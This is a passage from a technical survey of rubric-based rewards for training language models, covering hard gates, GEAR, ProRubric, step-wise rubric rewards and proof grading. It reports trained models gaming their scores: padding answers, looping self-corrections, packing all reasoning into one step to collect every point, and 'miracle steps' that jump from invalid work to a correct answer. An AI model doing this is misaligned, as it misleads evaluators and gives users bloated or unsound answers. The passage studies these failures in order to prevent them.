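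Suppose the same rubric deducts 5 points for leaving out a medical disclaimer. A reply that only asks the woman when the swelling began gives no advice, so it has nothing to disclaim. The penalty makes sense only for replies that give advice, so giving advice is an activation condition for it.

In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) define "false credit propagation" as a criterion adding or subtracting points even when the condition that justifies them is not met. This can happen even if the judge's verdict on every criterion is correct, so a better judge would not prevent it.

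A reply that fails a prerequisite deserves a lower score, but when an activation condition fails, the criterion is irrelevant and should not affect the score. Suppose a reply earns all 40 points that apply to it, and the rubric has a 10-point bonus that does not apply. Setting the bonus to zero but still dividing by 50 gives the reply 80 per cent. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, divides only by the weights of the criteria that apply, which would give 100 per cent. This is fairer when the question determines which criteria apply, but if the reply determines it, a model could avoid difficult criteria by giving no advice.

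### Hard gates

A hard gate withholds all credit unless its condition is met, while a discount withholds only part. Some gates apply to a single criterion and others to the whole score. In *Bank-World*, a reply that fails any mandatory criterion scores zero. For some tasks, the program enforces this by subtracting 1 per failure from a score of at most 1, then raising any negative result to zero. A penalty therefore acts as a gate when it is at least as large as the most a reply can otherwise earn. In the chest pain rubric, the penalty would have to be 45 points, but HealthBench allows at most 10.

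*KWBench* gives a reply 0.40 if it meets every mandatory criterion, and only then adds up to 0.35 and 0.25 for two groups of optional criteria. It justifies this gate by arguing that expertise requires getting every essential part right, since a well-written financial model with the wrong discount rate still does harm. Each mandatory criterion must also prevent a particular bad outcome. For example, in a task about an employee who is preparing a legal case, the reply must set goals he can meet alone, because he would blame his colleagues if he missed a shared one.

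*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a training gate with some tolerance. The reward is zero if any essential criterion scores below half, or if two or more are only partly met. Otherwise, the reward is the ordinary weighted sum.

*PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, found that a stricter rule from an earlier benchmark, Mind2Web 2, often failed to reward partial progress. That rule requires every critical criterion to hold and then averages the others. The replacement starts from the score on the critical criteria, $\bar{s}_{\text{crit}}$, and takes off at most 0.3 for failures on the rest:

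$$s = \max\{0,\ \bar{s}_{\text{crit}} - 0.3\,(1-\bar{s}_{\text{non}})\}$$

The table applies these rules to the man with chest pain. The decision to call an ambulance is the only critical criterion, and nine others support it. The third column is for a reply that tells him only to call an ambulance. The figures are percentages, and the *KWBench* row assumes equal pass rates in its two optional groups.

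| Rule | Wrong decision, nine others | Right decision, three others | Right decision only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 82 | 45 | 18 |
| Weighted sum behind a gate | 0 | 45 | 18 |
| Mind2Web 2 | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| *KWBench* | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| *PPT-Eval* | 0 | 80 | 70 |

Every gate scores the safe but incomplete reply in the second column above the dangerous one, whereas a sum would need a large weight to do so. The gates score a reply that gives only the right decision differently. Mind2Web 2's rule gives that reply zero, the same as the dangerous one, although following it would probably save the man's life.

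Gates also magnify the effect of judging errors. If a rubric has five mandatory criteria and the judge wrongly rejects each one 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, 23 per cent of perfect replies score zero. Under a weighted sum, each error would remove only that criterion's points.

A judge instructed to give "no more than 3 out of 5 if the advice is unsafe" may fail to apply the cap or apply it too early. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (Chen, Mu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model translate such rules into a fixed calculation before it sees any answer. The judge then gives only a verdict on each criterion, and a program calculates the score, for example by combining factuality with completeness before applying the safety cap. On four sets of answers with scores from 1 to 5, the method matched the reference score 0.6 to 6.8 percentage points more often than the main alternative,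 a judge that gives a score directly. Automatic checks confirm that the calculation can run, but not that it expresses what the rubric's author meant.

### GEAR: a discount for each failed condition

Lv and colleagues propose GEAR, which replaces gates with discounts. Before training, a small model, Qwen3-8B, reads each question and its rubric, but none of the answers. It first labels each criterion as a core requirement, bonus, penalty or condition. For each plausible pair, it then decides whether one criterion, the parent, must hold for the other, the child, to count. These links form a graph without loops. HealthBench rubrics have an average of 11.5 criteria and 10.9 links.

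A retention factor, $\lambda$, sets how much of the child's score remains if the parent fails completely. The examples come from the instructions given to the model that builds the graph.

| Relation | $\lambda$ | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak prerequisite | 0.6 | Suggests a muscle strain from frequent soccer | Adds that warm compresses may help |
| Strong prerequisite | 0.2 | Explains that a potassium level of 3.9 mmol/L is normal | Concludes that low potassium is probably not the main cause |
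| Activation | 0 | Mentions that the patient is pregnant | Recommends a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy (penalty) |

During training, the judge gives criterion $i$ a local score $p_i$ between 0 and 1, which GEAR treats as the probability that the criterion holds. GEAR then works down the graph from parents to children and calculates an adjusted score:

$$\hat{q}_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \mathrm{Pa}(i)} \big(\hat{q}_j + (1-\hat{q}_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

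Here $\mathrm{Pa}(i)$ is the set of parents of criterion $i$. A criterion without parents keeps its local score. The final score is the usual weighted sum, with $\hat{q}_i$ in place of the verdicts.

Suppose a reply concludes that low potassium is not the cause, and the judge gives that criterion 0.9. The reply hardly explains that the patient's level is normal, so the parent gets 0.1. The adjusted score is

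$$0.9 \times (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2) = 0.252$$

If the conclusion is worth 10 points, it now earns about 2.5 instead of 9 with the strong prerequisite. It would earn 5.8 with a weak prerequisite and 0.9 with an activation condition. If the parent had scored 0.9, the conclusion would have earned 8.3 with the strong prerequisite. Setting every $\lambda$ to 1 gives the plain sum, and setting them all to 0 with yes-or-no parents gives a hard gate.

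A reply gets the same discount whether it contradicts the parent criterion or just doesn't mention it. A correct conclusion with no stated reason therefore loses most of its credit. That suits an examiner who wants to see the working, but a patient may need only the conclusion.

The activation example has a more serious flaw. Suppose a pregnant woman gets a reply that recommends the unsafe drug and never mentions her pregnancy. The parent criterion, which checks whether the reply mentions pregnancy, scores close to zero, so the penalty almost disappears for a reply it should catch. The penalty should instead depend on whether the patient is pregnant, which the rubric's author knows from the question.

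GEAR also relies on local scores that may not be true probabilities, as Lv and colleagues acknowledge. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a judge may correctly separate met criteria from unmet ones, but by a wider margin for some criteria than others. Suppose two criteria are worth 10 points each. If meeting the first raises its score from 0.1 to 0.9, and meeting the second raises its score from 0.4 to 0.6, the first adds 8 points and the second only 2. Training on these scores favours the first criterion, though both carry the same weight.

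### How GEAR compared with sums and gates

Lv and colleagues trained two small models with GRPO, three times for each way of combining the scores. The rubrics and the training judge were the same throughout. A larger judge, Qwen3-32B, then graded answers to held-out questions.

| Model and benchmark | Plain sum | Hard gates | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HealthBench | 56.7 | 54.6 | 62.9 |
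| Qwen2.5-7B, WritingBench | 74.1 | 72.5 | 79.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PLawBench | 68.4 | 65.0 | 75.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HealthBench | 54.1 | 53.0 | 62.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WritingBench | 76.2 | 72.7 | 82.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PLawBench | 69.5 | 66.7 | 76.9 |

In all six comparisons, GEAR did best and hard gates did worse than the plain sum. Lv and colleagues suggest that hard gates discard valid partial credit when the judge makes mistakes. The hard gates used every link in the graph, about eleven per HealthBench rubric, and treated even weak prerequisites as all-or-nothing, so this result is not evidence against a gate on one critical decision.

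Another test suggests that much of the damage from hard gates comes from turning uncertain scores into yes or no. With Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers strengthened GEAR's discounts until a failed strong prerequisite left almost none of the child's credit and a failed weak one left 13 per cent. The parents' scores remained fractions, so a doubtful parent reduced the child's credit without removing all of it. The average over the three benchmarks was 68.0, lower than GEAR's normal 72.6 but higher than the plain sum's 66.4 and the hard gates' 64.0.

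To measure false credit directly, the researchers collected the set $D$ of cases in which a child scored at least 0.5 and its parent scored less. Leakage is the average share of the available points that the child still controls:

$$L = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D} \frac{|w_i|}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}\, s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the child's score after any discount. Leakage was 0.0922 with the plain sum, 0.0032 with GEAR and zero with hard gates. GEAR therefore removed 96.5 per cent of it. A child with a single strong prerequisite always keeps at least 20 per cent of its score, so most of the reduction must have come from activation links or from children with several failed parents.

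A rule could also eliminate leakage by suppressing everything, so the researchers measured how much of a child's score remains when both it and the parent score at least 0.5. The plain sum keeps all of it, GEAR keeps 27 per cent and hard gates keep 19 per cent. The figures for GEAR and hard gates are surprisingly low given that the parent holds, presumably because other parents or ancestors failed. On 300 hand-labelled cases, GEAR kept 65 per cent and hard gates 23 per cent. GEAR's leakage on those cases was 0.010, compared with 0.082 for the sum.

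The benchmark scores in the table are rubric scores, so they show that GEAR helps a model meet more criteria, but not that the extra points reflect better decisions. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, human evaluators preferred GEAR's in 72.9 per cent of the pairs that were not ties. But they were judging how well the answers fitted the rubric, not checking the facts as experts.

The gains depend on sensible links. Randomly rewiring the graph lowered Qwen2.5-7B's HealthBench score to 55.8, slightly below the plain sum. In a manual check of 180 links, 91.7 per cent were valid, and 87.3 per cent of those had the right type. The check covered only links the model had proposed, so it does not show how many the model missed. GEAR also can't represent alternatives, such as two treatments when a reply needs only one of them.

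A rubric author can get about half of GEAR's benefit without a graph by writing each condition into the text of the child criterion and using the plain sum. Averaged over both models and all three benchmarks, this raised the score from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR.

### ProRubric: groups that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, a method in which a language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a task, such as ruling out an emergency, planning tests and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns its points only if every criterion in it holds, and the method needs no links between individual criteria.

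Let $q_i$ be 1 if the reply meets a positive criterion or avoids a negative one, and 0 otherwise. If $T_k$ is the sum of the points in group $G_k$, ignoring their signs, the score is

$$R = \frac{1}{\sum_m T_m}\sum_k \Big(T_k \prod_{i \in G_k} q_i\Big)$$

One failure makes the product zero, so the group earns nothing. This changes what an easy criterion is worth. If the model meets each criterion independently with probability $p_i$, then improving $p_i$ for a criterion in group $G_k$ raises the expected score at the rate

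$$\frac{T_k}{\sum_m T_m} \times \prod_{j \in G_k,\, j \neq i} p_j$$

Suppose one group in the chest pain rubric contains the ambulance decision (10 points), the hospital tests (5) and the medicines to tell the doctors about (5). The model covers the medicines in 80 per cent of its replies. It then learns to mention the tests in every reply, up from 20 per cent. The table shows the average gain in points.

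| Chance of the right decision | Plain sum | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% | 4 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 4 | 6.4 |
| 90% | 4 | 11.5 |

Mentioning the tests earns few points on average if the model usually makes the wrong decision. If the model usually makes the right one, mentioning them earns more than it would if the criteria were scored separately and summed, because it often completes the group. The break-even point here is a 25 per cent chance that the rest of the group holds, which is the criterion's 5 points divided by the group's 20.

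The language model also rewrites each group as a short paragraph that ends with a failure clause, a condition (such as delaying urgent care) that cancels the group's credit whatever else the reply contains. These clauses add penalties that the original criteria may lack. The judge reads the paragraph and returns a single verdict, so no program checks that every part holds. The paragraphs have many parts, and judges often accept a criterion when a reply meets only part of it.

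In one example, a man has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric sorts the 32 criteria for this case into four groups: recognising an emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). A reply fails the emergency group if it does not direct him to urgent care. It also fails if it leaves out advice not to eat or drink, so a missing detail can cancel the credit for the most important decision.

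Before any training, the researchers tested the new scores with the same edits that had revealed the plain sum's flaws. Naming an item without analysing it had raised the summed score by 7.3 points. The same edit raised the ProRubric score by 2.2 points, and lowered the score by 0.3 when the researchers grouped the original criteria without rewording them. Adding a needless high-risk test had not lowered the summed score, but it lowered the ProRubric score by 5.8 points. Deleting the key recommendation still lowered the ProRubric score by only 2.2 points.

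### What grouping recovered

The next table shows Qwen3-4B's scores after medical training, averaged over three runs. As before, coverage uses each conversation's own HealthBench criteria, and appropriateness uses the physicians' separate criteria.

| How the verdicts combine | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Plain sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Original criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
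| Original criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with graded credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

The smaller model trained with ProRubric scores 10.8 points higher on appropriateness than the one trained on the sum and also covers more, but it is still 17.3 points below the untrained model. The larger Qwen3-8B scored 62.5 on appropriateness before training, 45.8 after training with ProRubric, and 29.5 after training on the sum. The smaller ProRubric model's reply to the message "My baby has a fever" met both physician criteria in 5,277 characters, about half the length of the reply from the model trained on the sum.

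Strict all-or-nothing groups do not seem essential. Graded credit, which gives each group one of four levels, did about as well. So did a judge that read the original checklist and scored the whole answer from 1 to 10. None of these variants scores every criterion separately and adds up the results.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote ProRubric's groups and graded the answers, which might have favoured those groups. When a different model wrote the groups, appropriateness changed by less than 2 points. When GPT-5.6-luna graded the answers instead, the sum scored 14.4, ProRubric 20.3 and word-for-word grouping 22.4. ProRubric still beat the sum with the new judge, but its rewritten groups no longer beat groups that kept the original wording.

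Points from one group can still make up for points lost in another. In the chest pain rubric, a reply with the wrong decision loses the 20-point group but can earn the other 35 points, or 64 per cent. A reply that completes only the 20-point group gets 36 per cent, so the dangerous reply still scores higher. In the car accident rubric, a reply that fails the emergency group can score 75 per cent. Adding material to complete other groups therefore still raises the score, and ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training.

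Putting all the criteria in a single group would stop this compensation, but it often leaves GRPO nothing to learn from, because GRPO relies on score differences between answers to the same prompt. If each answer has a 5 per cent chance of meeting every criterion, all eight sampled answers will fail about 66 per cent of the time and receive identical scores. With a single group, 63 to 66 per cent of batches did receive identical scores, and coverage ended 1.5 points below that of ordinary ProRubric.

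Grouping can also lower scores on tests that reward breadth. On ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions, ProRubric scored 61.1 and the plain sum scored 62.9. ProRubric's answers tended to summarise the main methods and omit niche ones that the other model listed.

Combining ProRubric with a penalty for moving away from the untrained model worked better than either alone. The penalty, with a KL coefficient of 0.01, left the summed rubric's appropriateness at 27.9 but raised ProRubric's to 48.0. Coverage was 30.5, lower than without the penalty but higher than before training. The answers averaged 4,900 characters.

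### The sum or the missing criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the ProRubric paper, reports the same reversal after training as Mahmoud and colleagues but explains it differently. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute it mainly to missing criteria, especially penalties for misleading or rambling replies, and propose adding such penalties as a next step. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to summing the criteria scores, because combining the same criteria differently reduces the damage.

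Word-for-word grouping is the cleanest test of the second explanation because it adds no penalties and keeps every criterion as written. In medicine, it recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 appropriateness points the model lost under the sum. All three grouped runs scored higher than all three summed runs, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance, and the method of combining verdicts does matter.

The holistic score recovered more, but it is a less clean test because a judge that gives one overall mark can take off points for rambling even if no criterion mentions it. That would partly make up for the missing criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues describe. ProRubric's failure clauses state such criteria explicitly, although removing them lowered the score by only 2.3 points.

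The researchers also tested the extra criterion on scope and fit, which had helped the summed rubric, with the other ways of combining verdicts, so readers can compare both remedies in the same medical setting.

| | Original criteria | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| Holistic score | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Adding the criterion raised the score by 8.2 points under the sum and 6.3 under ProRubric. Switching from the sum to ProRubric raised it by 10.8 points without the criterion and 8.9 with it. Each remedy works almost as well when the other is in place, which suggests that both explanations are partly right. The comparison somewhat overstates the added criterion's benefit, because that criterion overlaps with the physicians' criteria. Even with both remedies, the model scored at least 10 points lower than it did before training.

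The evidence differs by subject. The table below uses the four general appropriateness criteria described earlier. For one training run, it shows how many points each model scored above the model trained on the plain sum.

| | Medicine | Dialogue | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 31.1 | 7.4 | 11.2 |
| Original criteria, grouped word for word | 11.0 | 7.6 | 2.6 |
| Original criteria, one holistic score | not tested | 5.5 | 3.2 |
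| ProRubric | 20.4 | 6.6 | 10.0 |

Grouping the original criteria recovered the whole loss in dialogue but less than a quarter of it in science. Rewriting the science criteria one by one in ProRubric's style, while still adding up their scores, gained only about 2 points. ProRubric, which both groups and rewrites the criteria, gained 10.0 points in this run and an average of 7.5 over three runs.

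So in science, neither the sum nor the wording alone explains the loss. The researchers suspect that a judge struggles to check a plain list of several demanding science criteria at once. If so, a rubric author who groups such criteria also has to rewrite them as a single requirement that a judge can follow.

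## Judging whether each step of the reasoning is valid

Making one criterion depend on another determines when points count, but a judge may still give credit for invalid reasoning. A physics solution can meet the criterion "uses conservation of energy" by naming the principle, even if it then applies it incorrectly. Several recent designs have the judge examine each step.

### Present, true and valid

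A step is a part of an answer that adds a claim to what came before. A step verdict is a judge's decision about whether one step is present, true, or valid. A step is present if the answer contains it, true if its claim is correct, and valid if its claim follows from the question and the earlier steps.

Suppose the task is to find the landing speed of a 2 kg ball dropped from 5 metres, taking gravity as 10 m/s² and ignoring air resistance. The ball loses 100 joules of potential energy and lands at 10 m/s. The table shows an invented solution that reaches this answer.

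| Step | Present | True | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The potential energy lost equals the kinetic energy gained. | yes | yes | yes |
| 2. The ball loses 2 × 10 × 5 = 50 joules. | yes | no | no |
| 3. So ½ × 2 × v² = 50, which gives v² = 50. | yes | no | yes |
| 4. So v = 10 m/s. | yes | yes | no |

A rubric that checks only whether required elements are present gives this solution full marks. Comparing each claim with an answer key credits steps 1 and 4. Checking whether each step follows from the previous ones credits steps 1 and 3, just as examiners give credit for valid work that builds on an earlier error. Only this check shows that the last step doesn't follow, since the square root of 50 is about 7.1.

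### Miracle steps

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, call such a jump to a correct result a miracle step. In one example, a model solves a wrong equation, gets −827, and gives the correct answer, 73, on the next line.

They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, by rewarding only correct final answers. Four annotators then examined its solutions that reached the correct answer and sorted the flaws into six types. Of 131 flaws, 21 were miracle steps. The most common type, with 34 cases, was using an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out zero. Another 22 were coincidences, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4.

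The researchers also asked the model for answers without working and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. These included the correct answer for 83 per cent of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps and 63 per cent of those whose solutions had other flaws. On one of the tests, answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6 per cent of the time. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model memorised some answers during its original training, though they describe this evidence as correlational.

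To discourage such leaps, they replaced the answer reward with a rubric reward. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote a 10-point rubric for each training problem. The rubrics had to accept any valid method and require explicit links between steps. A small model learned to imitate Gemini's scores and then graded each solution as a whole during training.

The table compares flaws in solutions from the model trained on answers and the one trained on rubric scores.

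| Flaw | Trained on answers | Trained on rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Unchecked conditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unproven assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that do not affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Miracle steps fell by 71 per cent. This figure compares counts rather than rates, and it leaves out flawed solutions that Gemini gave full rubric marks, so the true reduction may be smaller.

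Mang and colleagues collected human labels to check their AI judge, and these labels suggest a smaller change. Among solutions with correct answers, the annotators found flaws in 38 per cent (152 of 403) of those from the answer-trained model and 33 per cent (153 of 457) of those from the rubric-trained model. Rubric training may therefore have changed the kind of flaw more than it reduced the share of flawed solutions.

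Rubric training helped the model solve more problems with sound reasoning. Each model made 1,024 attempts at every problem on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The answer-trained model produced at least one correct answer with reasoning that Gemini accepted on 26.7 per cent of problems, compared with 62.6 per cent for the rubric-trained model.

### Attaching rubric points to steps

A single score for a whole solution can't separate its good steps from its bad ones. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge check every step in 1,000 solutions from a small model. Half of the solutions with correct answers contained at least one wrong step, and 18.2 per cent of all steps in that group were wrong. In solutions with wrong answers, 49.9 per cent of the steps were right. Training on one score per solution would reinforce the wrong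 steps in the first group and discourage the right steps in the second.

Step-wise Rubrics as Rewards uses rubrics that GPT-5 wrote after comparing its own correct and flawed solutions to each problem. A rubric lists expected steps, pitfalls and optional bonuses. In one problem, $x + 1/y = 3$ and $y + 1/x = 4$, and the task is to find $xy + 1/(xy)$. The expected steps are to multiply the equations to get 12, expand the product to $xy + 2 + 1/(xy)$, and conclude that the answer is 10. The pitfall is dropping the 2 from the expansion, and the bonus is for finding the answer without solving for $x$ and $y$ separately.

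Training then works as follows.

1. The model writes eight solutions to the problem, each with numbered steps.
2. An AI judge, GPT-OSS-20B, decides whether each solution meets each rubric item and names the step that the item concerns.
3. A program converts the verdicts into points. The expected steps share 0.8 points, the bonuses share 1 point, and the pitfalls share a penalty of 1 point.
4. The program adds up the points for each step and compares them with the points for the same-numbered step in the other solutions.
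5. It adds the result to the usual advantage for a correct final answer.

For every word fragment in step $k$ of solution $i$, the advantage is

$$\hat{A}_{k,i} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma} + \frac{d_{k,i} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $r_i$ is weighted 90 per cent on the final answer and 10 per cent on the required format, and $d_{k,i}$ is the step's rubric score. The means and standard deviations are taken over the solutions to the same problem.

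Suppose the model writes four solutions in the required format. Three are correct, and one drops the 2 and gets 12. The final answer contributes 0.58 to every step of the correct solutions and −1.73 to every step of the flawed one. The rounded totals without the bonus are as follows.

| Step | Each correct solution | Flawed solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Multiply the equations | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 2. Expand the product | 1.15 | −3.46 |
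| 3. State the result | 1.15 | −3.46 |

The faulty expansion gets a large penalty, as intended. But the flawed solution's first step is correct and is still penalized, because all four solutions do it equally well, so the rubric adds nothing to offset the wrong answer. The third step follows from the second, yet it also gets the full penalty because the rubric requires a result of 10. The reward therefore depends mostly on whether the expected results appear at particular steps. Xie and colleagues use a separate judge to check whether each step is correct given the earlier ones, but they use its verdicts only for analysis, not in the reward.

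### Results against a summed rubric score

The next table gives the average percentage of correct final answers on six mathematics tests. The summed and step-wise methods used the same rubric items, judge and training problems.

| Training reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.4 | 54.6 |
| Final answer only, best method | 67.3 | 72.3 |
| Summed rubric score | 69.0 | 73.1 |
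| Step-wise rubric rewards | 72.5 | 75.8 |

Step-wise rewards beat the summed score by 3.6 points with the smaller model and 2.8 with the larger one. With two other judges, the smaller model averaged 70.9 and 71.0, which roughly halves its lead over the summed score.

The summed score also encouraged a kind of criterion stuffing in which the model kept rechecking its work. On AIME 2025, the smaller model trained on this score used an average of 25.4 self-correction phrases per answer, up from 0.9 before training. With step-wise rewards, the average was 14.8. After training on the summed score, 48.1 per cent of answers counted as looping under a broader definition that includes repeated headings and paragraphs, compared with 26.5 per cent with step-wise rewards.

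But the model could also exploit step-by-step scoring. When Xie and colleagues removed the comparison between solutions, the model learned to put all its reasoning into a single step that earned every available point, and its average accuracy fell to 56.8 per cent.

The evidence on the reasoning itself is weaker. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, 34.5 per cent of solutions had a correct answer and no faulty steps with the summed score, compared with 46.7 per cent with step-wise rewards. Xie and colleagues emphasise that no correct answer from the step-wise model contained a faulty step. But the summed model had only two correct answers with faulty steps, and the untrained model had none, so this is little evidence for the method.

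### Searching the text for checkpoints

*AutoRubric*, a training method for problems with pictures, is unrelated to the similarly named grading framework mentioned earlier. The model being trained tries each problem eight times. If more than three attempts reach the right answer, another model compares them and turns the steps they share into a rubric, with 3.5 checkpoints on average. The judge looks for these checkpoints in a new solution but does not judge each step. The rubric reward is the fraction of checkpoints found, and the method combines it with a reward for the final answer.

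The judge is instructed to search the reasoning for each requirement. The solution may imply an explanation, but it must state any calculation. The judge also accepts equivalent formulas, so it does more than match keywords. But a judge that looked only for "equates the energy lost with the energy gained" and "finds a speed of 10 m/s" would still give full credit to the ball solution. A sound but unusual solution could also miss checkpoints that the common method includes.

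Searching for checkpoints still improved the reasoning by one measure, which counted an answer as strictly correct if it was right and matched the conclusion of the model's own written reasoning. The table gives averages over five tests.

| Training reward | Correct answer (%) | Strictly correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.0 | 45.2 |
| Final answer only | 53.8 | 47.1 |
| Final answer and a judge without a rubric | 53.1 | 49.4 |
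| Final answer and checkpoints | 55.3 | 53.2 |

Training on answers alone widened the gap between the two columns from 3.8 to 6.7 points, while checkpoints narrowed it to 2.0. However, a strictly correct solution can still contain invalid steps, as long as its reasoning ends at the stated answer. The trained model still made some obvious leaps. In one case, it solved an equation to get 11, wrote that 11 was not among the options, and chose 12.

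### Grading proofs by marking scheme

A proof has no final value to check, so graders must judge the reasoning itself. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* tests AI judges on 435 model-written proofs for problems from major competitions, each proof scored from 0 to 7. Every problem has a marking scheme, which Gemini-2.5-Pro drafted from reference solutions.

The marking scheme for one algebra problem gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and 2 points for each of three later milestones. It gives no credit for merely stating a theorem, so a solution can't earn points just by naming the right principle. It also caps the score at 5 if the proof of a key lemma is flawed.

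The next table shows how often AI judges scored within one point of the experts, and how many points too generous they were on average. A negative figure means the judge was too harsh.

| Judge | Within one point, no scheme (%) | Within one point, with scheme (%) | Generosity, no scheme | Generosity, with scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5 | 74.9 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| o3 | 49.5 | 72.8 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
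| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 36.6 | 70.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.5 | 68.5 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o | 31.9 | 50.4 | 2.6 | 1.0 |

Two experts who marked the same proof gave scores within one point of each other 87.5 per cent of the time. The marking scheme helped every model judge, largely by making it mark more strictly. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

Total scores are only indirect evidence of how often a judge credits a listed milestone inside an invalid proof. *RefGrader* (2025) provides more direct evidence. When AI judges without reference solutions misgraded proofs that deserved 0 to 3 points, they mostly scored them a few points too high. The paper attributes this to a tendency to credit incomplete outlines.

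The instructions for judges are meant to prevent this. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena evaluation platform, the judge must put mathematical validity ahead of the marking scheme and credit an intermediate claim only if the proof justifies it. *QED-Nano* (2026), on training a small model to write proofs, compares five sets of grading instructions, and the strict set also puts validity ahead of the scheme. But the strict set says both that the judge must follow the scheme and that the scheme is advisory, so a judge could reasonably give or refuse credit for a milestone that the scheme lists but the proof reaches by an invalid route.

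A more direct test is to plant an error and see whether the judge deducts the right points. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* does this with 48 solutions to six problems from the 2025 US olympiad. Experts introduced errors that matched particular deductions in the marking scheme, with heavier penalties for errors in fundamental parts of the proof. Two experts agreed at a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76, and none of the 20 AI models tested agreed with the experts that well.

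The same study improved the grading by having a model argue for each score from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly judge how fair those arguments were. This raised kappa by 26.4 per cent over the best previous grader, without changing the underlying model.

### Where step verdicts fail

When every step must pass, small judging errors add up, as they do with hard gates. A judge that independently rejects each valid step 3 per cent of the time would approve every step of a flawless 20-step solution only 54 per cent of the time.

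Real judges both miss flawed reasoning and reject sound reasoning. The judge that Mang and colleagues used to find flawed reasoning missed 9 of the 304 solutions that people considered flawed and rejected 93 of the 555 that people considered sound. The step judge in Xie and colleagues' analysis also missed at least some errors. In their sample of 1,000 solutions, it approved every step of 18 that had wrong answers. Valid steps from the facts in the question can't lead to a wrong answer, so either the judge missed an error or the solution stopped before it was finished.

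The reward also depends on linking each rubric item to the right step. In a check of 664 items, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with human annotators 89.3 per cent of the time on whether the solution met the item. When both linked an item to a step, they chose the same step 80.7 per cent of the time, so roughly one in five of these items could affect the wrong part of a solution.

Step checks can also penalise brevity. When Mang and colleagues tested leading models on problems that tend to produce flawed solutions, their annotators rejected the reasoning behind 12 of o4-mini's 25 correct answers. The researchers note that o4-mini often left out intermediate steps, which made its reasoning hard to assess and may have increased the number of rejections. The model could have worked out those steps without writing them down.

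A model may also write a flawless derivation for an answer it already knew. The experiment that asked for answers without any working shows that models can often get them right. Such a derivation still helps a reader check the result, but it is weaker evidence that the model could solve a new problem of the same kind.

In medicine and law, the steps are rarely deductive. A swollen calf after a long flight is a good reason to suspect a clot, but it doesn't prove one, and a recent kick to the leg would change the assessment. A judge who asked whether the diagnosis strictly follows would reject almost every good medical answer, so the judge needs to ask whether the evidence is strong enough for the recommended action and whether the answer ignores a fact that would change that recommendation. Competent doctors may disagree about both. Legal arguments are similarly hard to judge when a court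 could reasonably distinguish an earlier case or apply an exception. Xie and colleagues tested their method only on mathematics and programming, and they acknowledge that steps and answers are harder to separate and verify in other kinds of work.

### When only the outcome should count

For some tasks, checking the reasoning may not be worthwhile. If thorough tests show that a program sorts customer records correctly, a faulty explanation of how it works does no harm to its users. Judging the explanation costs money and risks rejecting a good program. Even the relatively simple checkpoint search in *AutoRubric* made each training step about 40 per cent slower.

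Xie and colleagues' own programming results give this position some support. They trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems, using unit tests to check the final code. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Test | Unit tests only | With summed rubric | With step-wise rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 40.1 | 40.9 | 41.9 |
| HumanEval+ | 87.8 | 87.8 | 88.0 |
| MBPP+ | 77.3 | 75.1 | 76.6 |
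| TACO | 30.7 | 29.5 | 30.7 |

Adding the summed rubric made the model worse on two of the four tests. The step-wise rubric helped noticeably only on LiveCodeBench, and it helped far less there than in mathematics. Feedback on the steps seems to add little when the outcome check is already good.

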